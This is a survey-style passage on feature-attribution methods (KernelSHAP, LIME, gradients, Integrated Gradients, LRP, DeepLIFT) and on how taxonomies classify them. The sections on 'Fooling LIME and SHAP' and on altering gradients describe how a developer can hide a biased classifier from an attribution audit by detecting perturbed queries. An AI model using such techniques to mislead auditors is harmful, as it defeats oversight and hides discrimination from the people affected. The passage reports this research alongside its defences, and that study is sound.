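LIME's proximity weights are a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for weights with a better justification. They required a linear surrogate to match the model exactly at the original input and to give absent features no effect. They also required consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. A linear fit returns exactly these values if Ω is zero and each mask has the weight

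$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where |z′| is the number of features present. This regression is KernelSHAP.

The weights are quite different from LIME's. For a 20-word sentence, a mask that keeps 1 or 19 words has a weight of 0.05, while one that keeps 10 has a weight of about 0.000001. Nearly empty inputs therefore get the same weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty inputs the least.

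For the empty and the full mask, the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the surrogate to match the model there:

$$\phi_0 = f(x'), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x)$$

Together, the two constraints give completeness. Lundberg and Lee use them to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes another option, replacing the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

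In the toy model, the constraints are φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = 2, and the six remaining masks all have a weight of 1/3. Since x1 and x2 are interchangeable, both get the same score a, which leaves 2 − 2a for x3. The squared errors over the six masks add up to

$$2(1-a)^2 + 2(1-2a)^2 + 2a^2$$

which is smallest at a = 0.5. The scores are (0.5, 0.5, 1), the Shapley values. They match the fit at p = 0.5, but the two surrogates differ. The earlier one misses every output by 0.25, while KernelSHAP's is exact for the empty and full inputs and misses four of the six others by 0.5. Its purpose is to compute Shapley values rather than to imitate the model closely, which is one reason that surveys disagree about where to place it.

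With many features, KernelSHAP has to sample masks. Each model output then helps to estimate every feature's score. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found this much more accurate than averaging over random orders in tests on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 out of 100. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the result still depends on how the method fills in missing features, which the weights don't determine.

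### Instability

Two runs of LIME on the same input draw different masks, so they can return different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty introduced by fitting the surrogate.

This noise comes from the surrogate's misfit. If the model were exactly linear in the masks, any sufficiently varied sample would give the same coefficients. In the toy model at p = 0.5, the standard error of each score is about 0.05 with 100 masks and 0.016 with 1,000. Limiting the number of features can magnify small differences between runs. With K = 2, the surrogate keeps x3 and one of the two interchangeable features, x1 or x2, depending on which masks were randomly sampled. As a result, x1 might appear to matter and x2 not to in one run, and the opposite might happen in the next.

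Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of altered images grows. However, the number their theorem requires rises with the seventh power of the number of super-pixels, and they call the guarantee poor when there are many. The default is 1,000 altered images for an image with around 100 super-pixels, so a user can't rely on the theorem to check whether a particular explanation has settled. The user can check by running LIME several times and comparing the scores. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but only hides how much they depend on the random choice of masks.

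Scores can also change when the input changes slightly. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which methods that alter the input gave less consistent explanations for similar inputs than gradient methods did. More samples would not necessarily fix this, because the model itself may behave differently on two similar inputs.

### How local is the neighbourhood?

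With LIME's default settings for images, the surrogate is only loosely local. Garreau and Mardaoui explain that LIME keeps each super-pixel with probability 1/2 and fills each of the others with its own average colour. With 100 super-pixels, nearly all the altered images keep between 35 and 65 of them. The weights favour images close to the original, but the sample contains hardly any, so the surrogate mostly reflects how the model treats images with about half their super-pixels replaced.

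The weights matter more when there are only a few features. Using the default image weights on the toy model changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to about (0.23, 0.23, 0.99). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* likewise found that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights attribute non-linear effects differently.

Replacing a super-pixel with its average colour barely changes the image if the super-pixel is already almost uniform. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the super-pixel's score could then be near zero even if the model depends on it, as a classifier might depend on a patch of plain blue sky. Users can choose another replacement colour, but this may make the images less natural.

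KernelSHAP addresses the arbitrariness of the weights by choosing them to meet certain requirements, so the choice is only as convincing as those requirements. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings also lead to recognisable coefficients, so the Shapley weights are one principled choice among several. Knab and colleagues list variants of LIME that change the sampling, but warn that improving locality can increase computing time.

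### Interactions between features

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. One example is Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape covers k super-pixels, LIME gives each a score of about 1/2^(k−1). With five super-pixels, each scores about 1/16, for a total of about 5/16, although blanking out any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley values would be 1/5 each.

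Like Shapley values, the scores can't show how features interact. At p = 0.5, two features each get a score of 0.5 whether either one alone is enough to raise the output to 1 or both are needed.

Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, address this by fitting a surrogate with terms for pairs of features. Besides the Shapley values, it returns an interaction index for each pair, negative for redundant features and positive for complementary ones. In the toy model, the index for x1 and x2 is −1, and it would be +1 if both were necessary. The pair terms also remove the fitting error, because the toy model has no interaction among all three features. However, the explanation is longer, because 20 words have 190 pairs.

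### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

Most altered inputs don't look like real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier while a regulator checks it with attributions. The company combines the biased classifier f with a harmless one, ψ, and a detector that tells real records from altered ones:

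$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ appears to be real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Real applicants get the biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless classifier.

Slack and colleagues built such classifiers for three datasets: COMPAS, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, with 1,994 US communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race, or only gender for German Credit. The harmless ones used a decoy feature, which for the first two datasets was synthetic and unrelated to race. The detector was a random forest trained on real records and on copies altered as LIME or SHAP would alter them.

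| Result on held-out records | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's top feature moved to the decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP's top feature moved away from race or gender | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Agreement with the biased classifier, LIME version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with the biased classifier, SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's score went from 0 to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. With two decoys, it removed race from first place for only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of Communities and Crime records. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the scores over several features. The classifiers built to attack SHAP also gave different predictions from the biased classifier on up to a quarter of real records, so they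 didn't fully preserve the behaviour they were meant to hide.

The attack depends on the detector. Slack and colleagues measured the detector's quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered records it catches with the share of its detections that are correct. LIME resisted the attack until F1 reached about 0.8 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to weaken at about 0.45 but failed gradually. Changing LIME's kernel width made no difference. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results.

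The weakness comes from the altered inputs and has little to do with the regression, so a leave-one-out test that queries equally unrealistic records could be fooled in the same way. Comparing decisions across groups would have exposed the bias in the LIME versions without any attribution, because they still sorted real people purely by race or gender.

Several defences make the altered inputs more realistic. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys proposals to sample from a local neighbourhood, generate realistic records, or fill in missing features with *knockoffs*, synthetic values that preserve the statistical relations between features. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead looks for anomalies in the classifier's outputs, then uses the same technique to improve the explanations. The method reduced the attack's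 effect on several datasets, more easily for SHAP than for LIME. However, it needs realistic samples, which can be expensive to collect, and it doesn't cover a developer who uses the attack only some of the time.

Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping that an attack would have to fool both. The combined score resisted attacks until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, after which its resistance declined gradually. But they tested it only with detectors built against LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a detector built against the combination.

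### Surrogates for language models

Like MExGen, a surrogate for a language model needs a way to turn responses into numbers. The gSMILE method, described in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), removes or replaces words in a prompt and measures how far each new response is from the original response. It uses the *word mover's distance*, the least total movement between word embeddings that turns one text into the other. gSMILE weights each altered prompt by its similarity to the original prompt, fits a linear model to the distances and shows the coefficients as a heatmap over the prompt.

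Dehghani and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, all of which were already old when the paper appeared. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and 32 altered versions, the weighted R² was about 0.70 for each model, so the linear surrogate did not explain around 30% of the variation even for a six-word prompt. R² was highest with 32 versions and fell when they used more, probably in part because a linear model fits a few points more easily than many.

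The scores were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Dehghani and colleagues added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The overlap (shared words divided by all words in either set) was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. Over ten repeated runs on the unchanged prompt, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.005 for GPT-3.5 to 0.066 for Llama. Neither test can separate instability in the surrogate from instability in the language model.

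The gSMILE paper presents a correlation of 0.994 as evidence of faithfulness. The correlation is between each model's accuracy on published benchmarks and how well gSMILE's scores matched keywords that the researchers had marked as important. It rests on only three models, two of which had the same matching score. Agreement with chosen keywords measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, rather than faithfulness, and a model's benchmark accuracy does not show whether an explanation of its answers is correct.

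## How does attribution by gradients work?

A gradient method differentiates the model's output with respect to each input feature. It can do this from the original input alone, whereas input interventions and local surrogates run the model on many altered inputs. Software computes the derivatives for all features in one *backward pass*, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input.

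### Weights and contributions

A derivative measures the response to a very small change in a feature, not how much the feature's present value contributes to the output. The two differ even in a linear model. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as

$$\text{price} = 2{,}000 \times \text{area} + 10{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms}$$

and the house has 100 square metres and one bathroom. The derivatives are 2,000 for area and 10,000 for bathrooms, because one more bathroom adds more than one more square metre. But the area contributes 200,000 to the price and the bathroom only 10,000. The derivative also depends on units. If the area were in square feet, its weight would fall to about 186, while its contribution would stay the same. In general, a linear model with weights w has derivative wi for feature i, and the feature contributes wi·xi.

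Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of the weight as the measure of importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x a linear function approximates it:

$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}(z_i - x_i)$$

The weights of this approximation are the derivatives at x, and the **plain gradient** uses them as scores:

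$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient in each of the three colour channels and kept the largest as the pixel's score. The highest-scoring pixels are those that need the smallest change to move the class score. To test whether these pixels lie on the object, they turned the maps into bounding boxes for a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, though this is not quite the same as information about what the network used.

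**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This recovers the contributions in the linear model, 200,000 and 10,000. For other models, it gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the feature were zero (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016, *Not Just A Black Box*).

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the image always gives black pixels a score of zero if 0 stands for black. The map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognised it. The multiplication also copies the image's edges into the map, which makes the map look sharper whether or not the classifier uses those edges.

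The scores can also jump when the input changes only slightly. If a model outputs ReLU(x − 10), the output and the score are both 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the derivative is now 1, so the score is 10.01.

### Noisy gradients

Plain gradient maps of photographs usually look grainy, with high scores on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues considered whether the network might depend on those pixels, or whether the derivatives might fluctuate so quickly that their values at a single point mean little. To examine the second possibility, they moved gradually from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply.

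**SmoothGrad** therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, their greater coherence is evidence of plausibility, but it cannot rule out the first explanation, that the graininess accurately reflected the network and SmoothGrad blurred it.

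*AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies are not valid images. A pure white pixel is already at its maximum, so half of the noisy values for it are impossible. According to the paper, noise from such samples makes up as much as 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Neither smoothing nor multiplying by the input solves saturation. In the toy model f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + min(1, 2x3), both terms are saturated at the input (1, 1, 1), so the plain gradient is (0, 0, 0), and multiplying it by the input doesn't change it. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives roughly (0.0002, 0.0002, 0.012), because very few noisy copies land where the function still rises.

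Some saturation comes only from the model's last step, which converts a score into a probability. At a probability of 0.999, the derivative of that step is about 0.001, so a confident prediction has almost no gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by explaining the score instead of the probability. That would not help with the toy model, which saturates before the last step.

**Integrated Gradients**, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

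$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With the toy model's baseline of (0, 0, 0), every feature equals α at each point of the line. The first term is then min(1, 2α), which rises until α = 0.5 and stays flat afterwards. Its derivative with respect to x1 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The second term is also min(1, 2α), but its derivative with respect to x3 is 2 on the first half. This gives

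$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \int_0^{0.5} 1\,d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \phi_3 = \int_0^{0.5} 2\,d\alpha = 1$$

The scores (0.5, 0.5, 1) add up to 2, as completeness requires.

A program can rarely compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. On the toy model, 5 points give a total of 1.6 and 25 points give 1.92. The user knows the total should be 2, so they can see the error and add points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to get within 5% of the correct total, and up to 1,000 for a translation system.

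Sundararajan and colleagues justified Integrated Gradients with axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution from faults in the model or the effects of unnatural altered inputs. One axiom, *sensitivity*, requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this wherever the model saturates. The other axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. Several methods satisfy both, so the researchers added axioms to single out Integrated Gradients. Other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* offers replacement sets of axioms.

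The method has also exposed a design fault in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues found that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

### Propagation rules

Integrated Gradients evaluates the ordinary derivative at many points. Other methods make a single backward pass but replace the derivative with a different rule in some or all layers.

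**Guided backpropagation**, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes only what happens at ReLUs. The ordinary gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative. An older method, the deconvolutional network, instead blocks every negative signal. Guided backpropagation does both:

| ReLU's input | Signal arriving from above | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
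|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| positive | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| negative | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting pictures are sharp. But Shrikumar and colleagues note that discarding negative signals can hide features that count against the prediction, and that the method still gives zeros under saturation.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) passes the output itself backwards, dividing it among the neurons of each layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a *conservation* requirement, which says that the relevances R in every layer must add up to the output:

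$$f(x) = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Their basic rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input supplied. If ai is the activation of neuron i and wik is the weight from i to k, then

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

For example, take a layer with two neurons whose activations are 2 and 1, feeding two neurons above:

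- Neuron A has weights 1 and 2, so it receives 2 from each of the lower neurons. If A's relevance is 1, each gets 0.5.
- Neuron B has weights 3 and −2, so it receives 6 and −2, a total of 4. If B's relevance is 2, the lower neurons get 2 × 6/4 = 3 and 2 × (−2)/4 = −1.

The lower neurons end up with 3.5 and −0.5. These add up to 3, the total relevance of A and B.

Conservation alone does not make the scores meaningful. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that splits relevance in proportion to absolute size, which would give B's inputs 1.5 and 0.5. The total is still right, but the second input appears to support B even though it lowered B.

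The basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 6 and −5.9, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 60 and −59. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Explainability* that a variant called LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. With a constant of 0.9, the scores become 6 and −5.9. These are more stable, but they add up to 0.1 instead of 1, so relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

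LRP's basic rule does not solve saturation either. A network can compute min(1, s) as 1 − ReLU(1 − s). At the toy model's input, both ReLUs output 0, so all the relevance goes to the constants and all three features get 0.

**DeepLIFT**, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the baseline and the input and uses the differences between the two runs. Its *Rescale* rule replaces the derivative of a ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. In the first term of the toy model, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so this ratio is 0.5, whereas the derivative at −1 is 0. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 lowers the ReLU's input by 1, which the rule counts as lowering the ReLU's output by 0.5 and raising the model's output by 0.5. The same steps give 0.5 for x2 and 1 for x3. These values match Integrated Gradients here, and DeepLIFT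 needs only one backward pass to compute them.

The disadvantage is that the scores can depend on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks, which have the same output for every input:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable because two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. The objection is weaker for someone who wants to explain the network's internal computation and not only the function it computes.

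**Grad-CAM** stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer consists of many feature maps, each a coarse grid showing where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result, enlarged to the size of the input image, highlights a region rather than individual pixels. Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying this result by the output of guided backpropagation, so it also has the problems caused by discarding negative signals.

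### Cost, access and text

Testing every pixel of a 100 by 100 image with leave-one-out takes 10,001 runs of the model. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 of each. However, the user needs access to the model's gradients or, for LRP and DeepLIFT, to its individual layers.

Words are discrete, so gradient methods differentiate a text model's output with respect to the word embeddings. This gives each word a vector of derivatives, which the user must reduce to one score. If a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.3), the user can take the gradient's length, about 0.58, which measures sensitivity but has no sign. The user can also multiply the gradient and embedding number by number and add the products, which gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This is the text version of gradient × input. Adding up a word's Integrated Gradients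 scores in the same way keeps that method complete.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their zero-embedding baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that the zero vector is not a valid input. Most points between it and a real sentence are not sentences either, so gradient methods can also run a text model on inputs unlike its training data.

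Language models that write long answers add another difficulty, because every new word is a separate prediction with its own attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that noise can accumulate over these steps. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. In each attention layer, the model computes a value vector vi for every earlier word i and mixes these vectors using attention weights. To explain the next word, Grad-ELLM does the following:

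1. It takes the score the model gives that word before converting scores to probabilities.
2. It computes the gradient of this score with respect to each number, or *channel*, in the attention layer's output. This gives the channel weights wc.
3. It gives each earlier word a weight λi that reflects how well the word matches what the model is looking for at this position. It rescales these matches to run from 0 to 1 instead of using the model's own attention weights, which tend to concentrate on a few words.
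4. It multiplies the two kinds of weight by the value vector, adds up the channels and sets negative results to zero:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

5. It combines the results over the selected layers, then repeats the process for the next word of the answer.

Suppose a model is about to write "Negative" as its verdict on "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", and the weights of two channels are 2 and −1. "Unfulfilling" has λ = 0.5 and the value vector (1, 0.5), so it scores 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75. "Drama" has λ = 1 and the value vector (0.2, 1), so its sum is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which becomes 0, although attention alone would have ranked it first.

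Grad-ELLM needs no extra forward passes, but because it sets negative results to zero, it cannot show which words counted against "Negative". Part of the score for "drama" may also belong to the words before it, because in the later layers its value vector already contains information from them.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A map that outlines a dog may look convincing because it resembles the photograph. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation changed very little until the randomisation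 reached the lower layers.

Theory supports the result for guided backpropagation. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks essentially recover the input image instead of reflecting how the network produces its output. They also report proofs that many other attribution methods are not properly sensitive to a model's parameters.

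Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the check in 2023, arguing that it favours noisy maps and that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's activity intact, so some similarity between the maps before and after is to be expected. Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the maps look similar, because the outlines of the photograph remain visible even when the gradient is random. Passing the check proves little, because a method that returned random scores every time would pass.

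### Changing the gradient without changing predictions

According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that an adversary can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. One way is to alter the input. The derivatives fluctuate so quickly that an invisible change to a photograph can move the highlights to other parts of the image.

Another way is to alter the model. Suppose every real record in a dataset contains the same salary twice, as x1 and x2, and an honest model uses only x3:

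$$f(x) = x_3, \qquad g(x) = x_3 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$$

The two models agree on every real record, because x1 equals x2 in all of them, but the gradient is (0, 0, 1) for f and (100, −100, 1) for g. Integrated Gradients also gives (100, −100, 1) for g at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, even though these scores satisfy completeness. Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME and SHAP likewise depended on how a model behaves on records that never occur.

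One defence is to make the model smoother. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed that replacing the sharp corner of each ReLU with a curve makes maps more resistant to altered inputs. This wouldn't help with g, whose slope is the same everywhere. A better defence for g is to ignore directions in which real data never vary. In real records, x1 and x2 change together, and along that direction the 100 and the −100 cancel, leaving (0, 0, 1). However, nobody has an exact description of the directions in which real photographs vary.

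### Dependence on the baseline

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT solve saturation by using a baseline, so their scores depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline for the toy model is (1, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), the first term is at its cap along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients then gives (0, 0, 1), so x2 no longer appears to matter. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero whatever the network does with them, as they do with gradient × input.

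Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. They point out that a near-zero output is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that photograph might reflect the alteration. A black image and an image of pure noise both contain no signal, so the recommendation still allows more than one baseline.

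Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any single one. Shrikumar and colleagues do this with their shuffled DNA sequences, and the Expected Gradients method does it with baselines drawn from the data. For the toy model, averaging the results for the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) gives (0.25, 0.25, 1). These scores add up to 1.5, which is the output of 2 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. The user still has to decide which baselines to include.

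Shrikumar and colleagues argue that plain gradients are limited by their lack of a baseline, because they describe the model only at the input itself. Gradient × input does have a baseline, since multiplying the gradient by the feature's value amounts to comparing that value with zero.

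## Where do published taxonomies draw the lines, and which methods do they place differently?

Researchers agree on how LIME works but disagree about what kind of method it is. Some taxonomies classify it as a method that changes the input, others as one that replaces the model, and one gives it both labels. Taxonomies also differ on where to place SHAP and LRP. These differences matter because people often compare whole classes of methods. Someone who claims that gradient methods beat perturbation methods, for instance, may or may not be counting LIME as a perturbation method.

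### Two, three or four classes

The coarsest taxonomies have two classes. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT paper divides earlier methods into those that perturb the input and run the network forwards, and those that send a signal backwards from the output. Under this split, LIME is a perturbation method because it queries the model on altered inputs and sends nothing backwards. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, a paper about LIME and SHAP, follows the same usage in its title. GECOBench also has two classes, but its name for the non-gradient class covers LIME's regression as well as its queries.

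In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova et al. (2020) divide explainability methods into gradient, perturbation and simplification methods. They test two perturbation methods: occlusion, which replaces each word with zeros, and a sampling estimate of the Shapley value. LIME is the only simplification method they test. They also cite a 2004 method that uses genetic programming to extract rules from an opaque model, so the simplification class seems to include any method that builds a simpler stand-in for the model.

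Their results show how much the classification of one method can change the average for a class. They scored each method on several properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, and averaged the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For a BERT model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, LIME scored 0.81, occlusion 0.52 and Shapley sampling 0.48. The perturbation methods average 0.60 if LIME is counted among them and 0.50 if it is not.

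Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, review ways to explain models that learn from amino-acid sequences as other language models learn from text. They take four classes of methods from an earlier review: gradient, perturbation, surrogate and decomposition. They give LIME as an example of a surrogate method and LRP as an example of decomposition. They class SHAP as a perturbation method because it measures a feature's contribution across combinations of features.

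Hunklinger and Ferruz also classify explanations by where their information comes from: the training sequences, the prompt, the model's components or the output sequence. They discuss gradient methods under the prompt, perturbation and surrogate methods under the output sequence, and LRP under the model's components, alongside attention heads and individual neurons. These assignments are debatable because some methods use more than one source. Perturbation methods change the prompt and measure the output, and gradient methods work back through the model's components to the prompt. The classification therefore depends on which source the reviewers consider the main one.

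### Classes within classes

Lyu and colleagues use a hierarchy in which one class, *counterfactual intervention*, contains methods that erase or change something and observe the effect on the prediction. They divide this class into methods that change the input and methods that change something inside the model. They place leave-one-out, Anchors, LIME and SHAP in the input branch, and introduce surrogates as a generalisation of erasing features.

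Another class, *backpropagation*, contains gradient methods, which use the ordinary derivative, and propagation methods, which use custom rules. Integrated Gradients is a gradient method in this scheme and LRP is a propagation method. Guided backpropagation is also a propagation method because it changes the rule at ReLUs, although Atanasova and colleagues list it with the gradient methods.

Lyu and colleagues use two terms in ways that can confuse readers who know them from elsewhere. Their "input intervention" includes removing training examples as well as features, so they put influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had been missing, in the same branch as leave-one-out. Influence functions would not qualify under the narrower definition of rerunning an unchanged model on an altered input, because removing a training example could change the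 model. Lyu and colleagues also use "perturbation" only for changing a feature's value, such as replacing "great" with "good", and call deletion or masking "erasure". Most other researchers treat erasure as a standard kind of perturbation.

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) labels each of 50 papers separately by its *explainability technique* and by the *operation* that makes the technique possible. Techniques include feature importance (29 papers) and surrogate models (8 papers). Operations include first-derivative saliency, LRP and input perturbation. The survey classifies LIME's technique as a surrogate model and its operation as input perturbation, which is consistent with both sides of the disagreement about LIME.

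However, the two labels are not fully independent. Danilevsky and colleagues define input perturbation as generating random variations of the input *and training an explainable model on them*, so their definition of the operation already includes the surrogate. Leave-one-out alters the input but trains no second model, so it doesn't fit this definition or any other operation on their list, which they acknowledge is incomplete.

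LRP is an operation in this scheme, so it can serve more than one technique. Danilevsky and colleagues' text cites a 2018 paper by Nina Poerner and colleagues as an example of LRP used for feature importance, but their summary table lists the same paper under surrogate models. This may be because they assigned each paper to its main category. No single category fits this paper well, because it compares several explanation methods.

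### Five mathematical choices

Sarpong and Commey organise their survey around the choices that someone has to make before an attribution is well defined:

| Choice | What it settles | Examples of methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP |
| Reference | what to compare the input with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP |
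| Path | how to get from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients, Guided IG, Blur IG |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as local | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | what quantity to pass back through the layers | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Guided IG and Blur IG are variants of Integrated Gradients. Guided IG adapts its path to the gradients along the way, and Blur IG uses a path of progressively less blurred copies of an image.

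Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each appear twice in the table because one method can involve several of these choices. Occlusion could be repeated too, since it also needs a reference value to replace the missing feature. The choices help describe a method precisely, but they don't divide methods into separate classes.

Sarpong and Commey use four families: Shapley, path, gradient and backpropagation, and perturbation methods. They place LIME in the perturbation family and KernelSHAP in the Shapley family, yet they point out that KernelSHAP is a special case of LIME with particular weights and no complexity penalty. Changing LIME's regression weights and removing its penalty therefore moves it to a different family.

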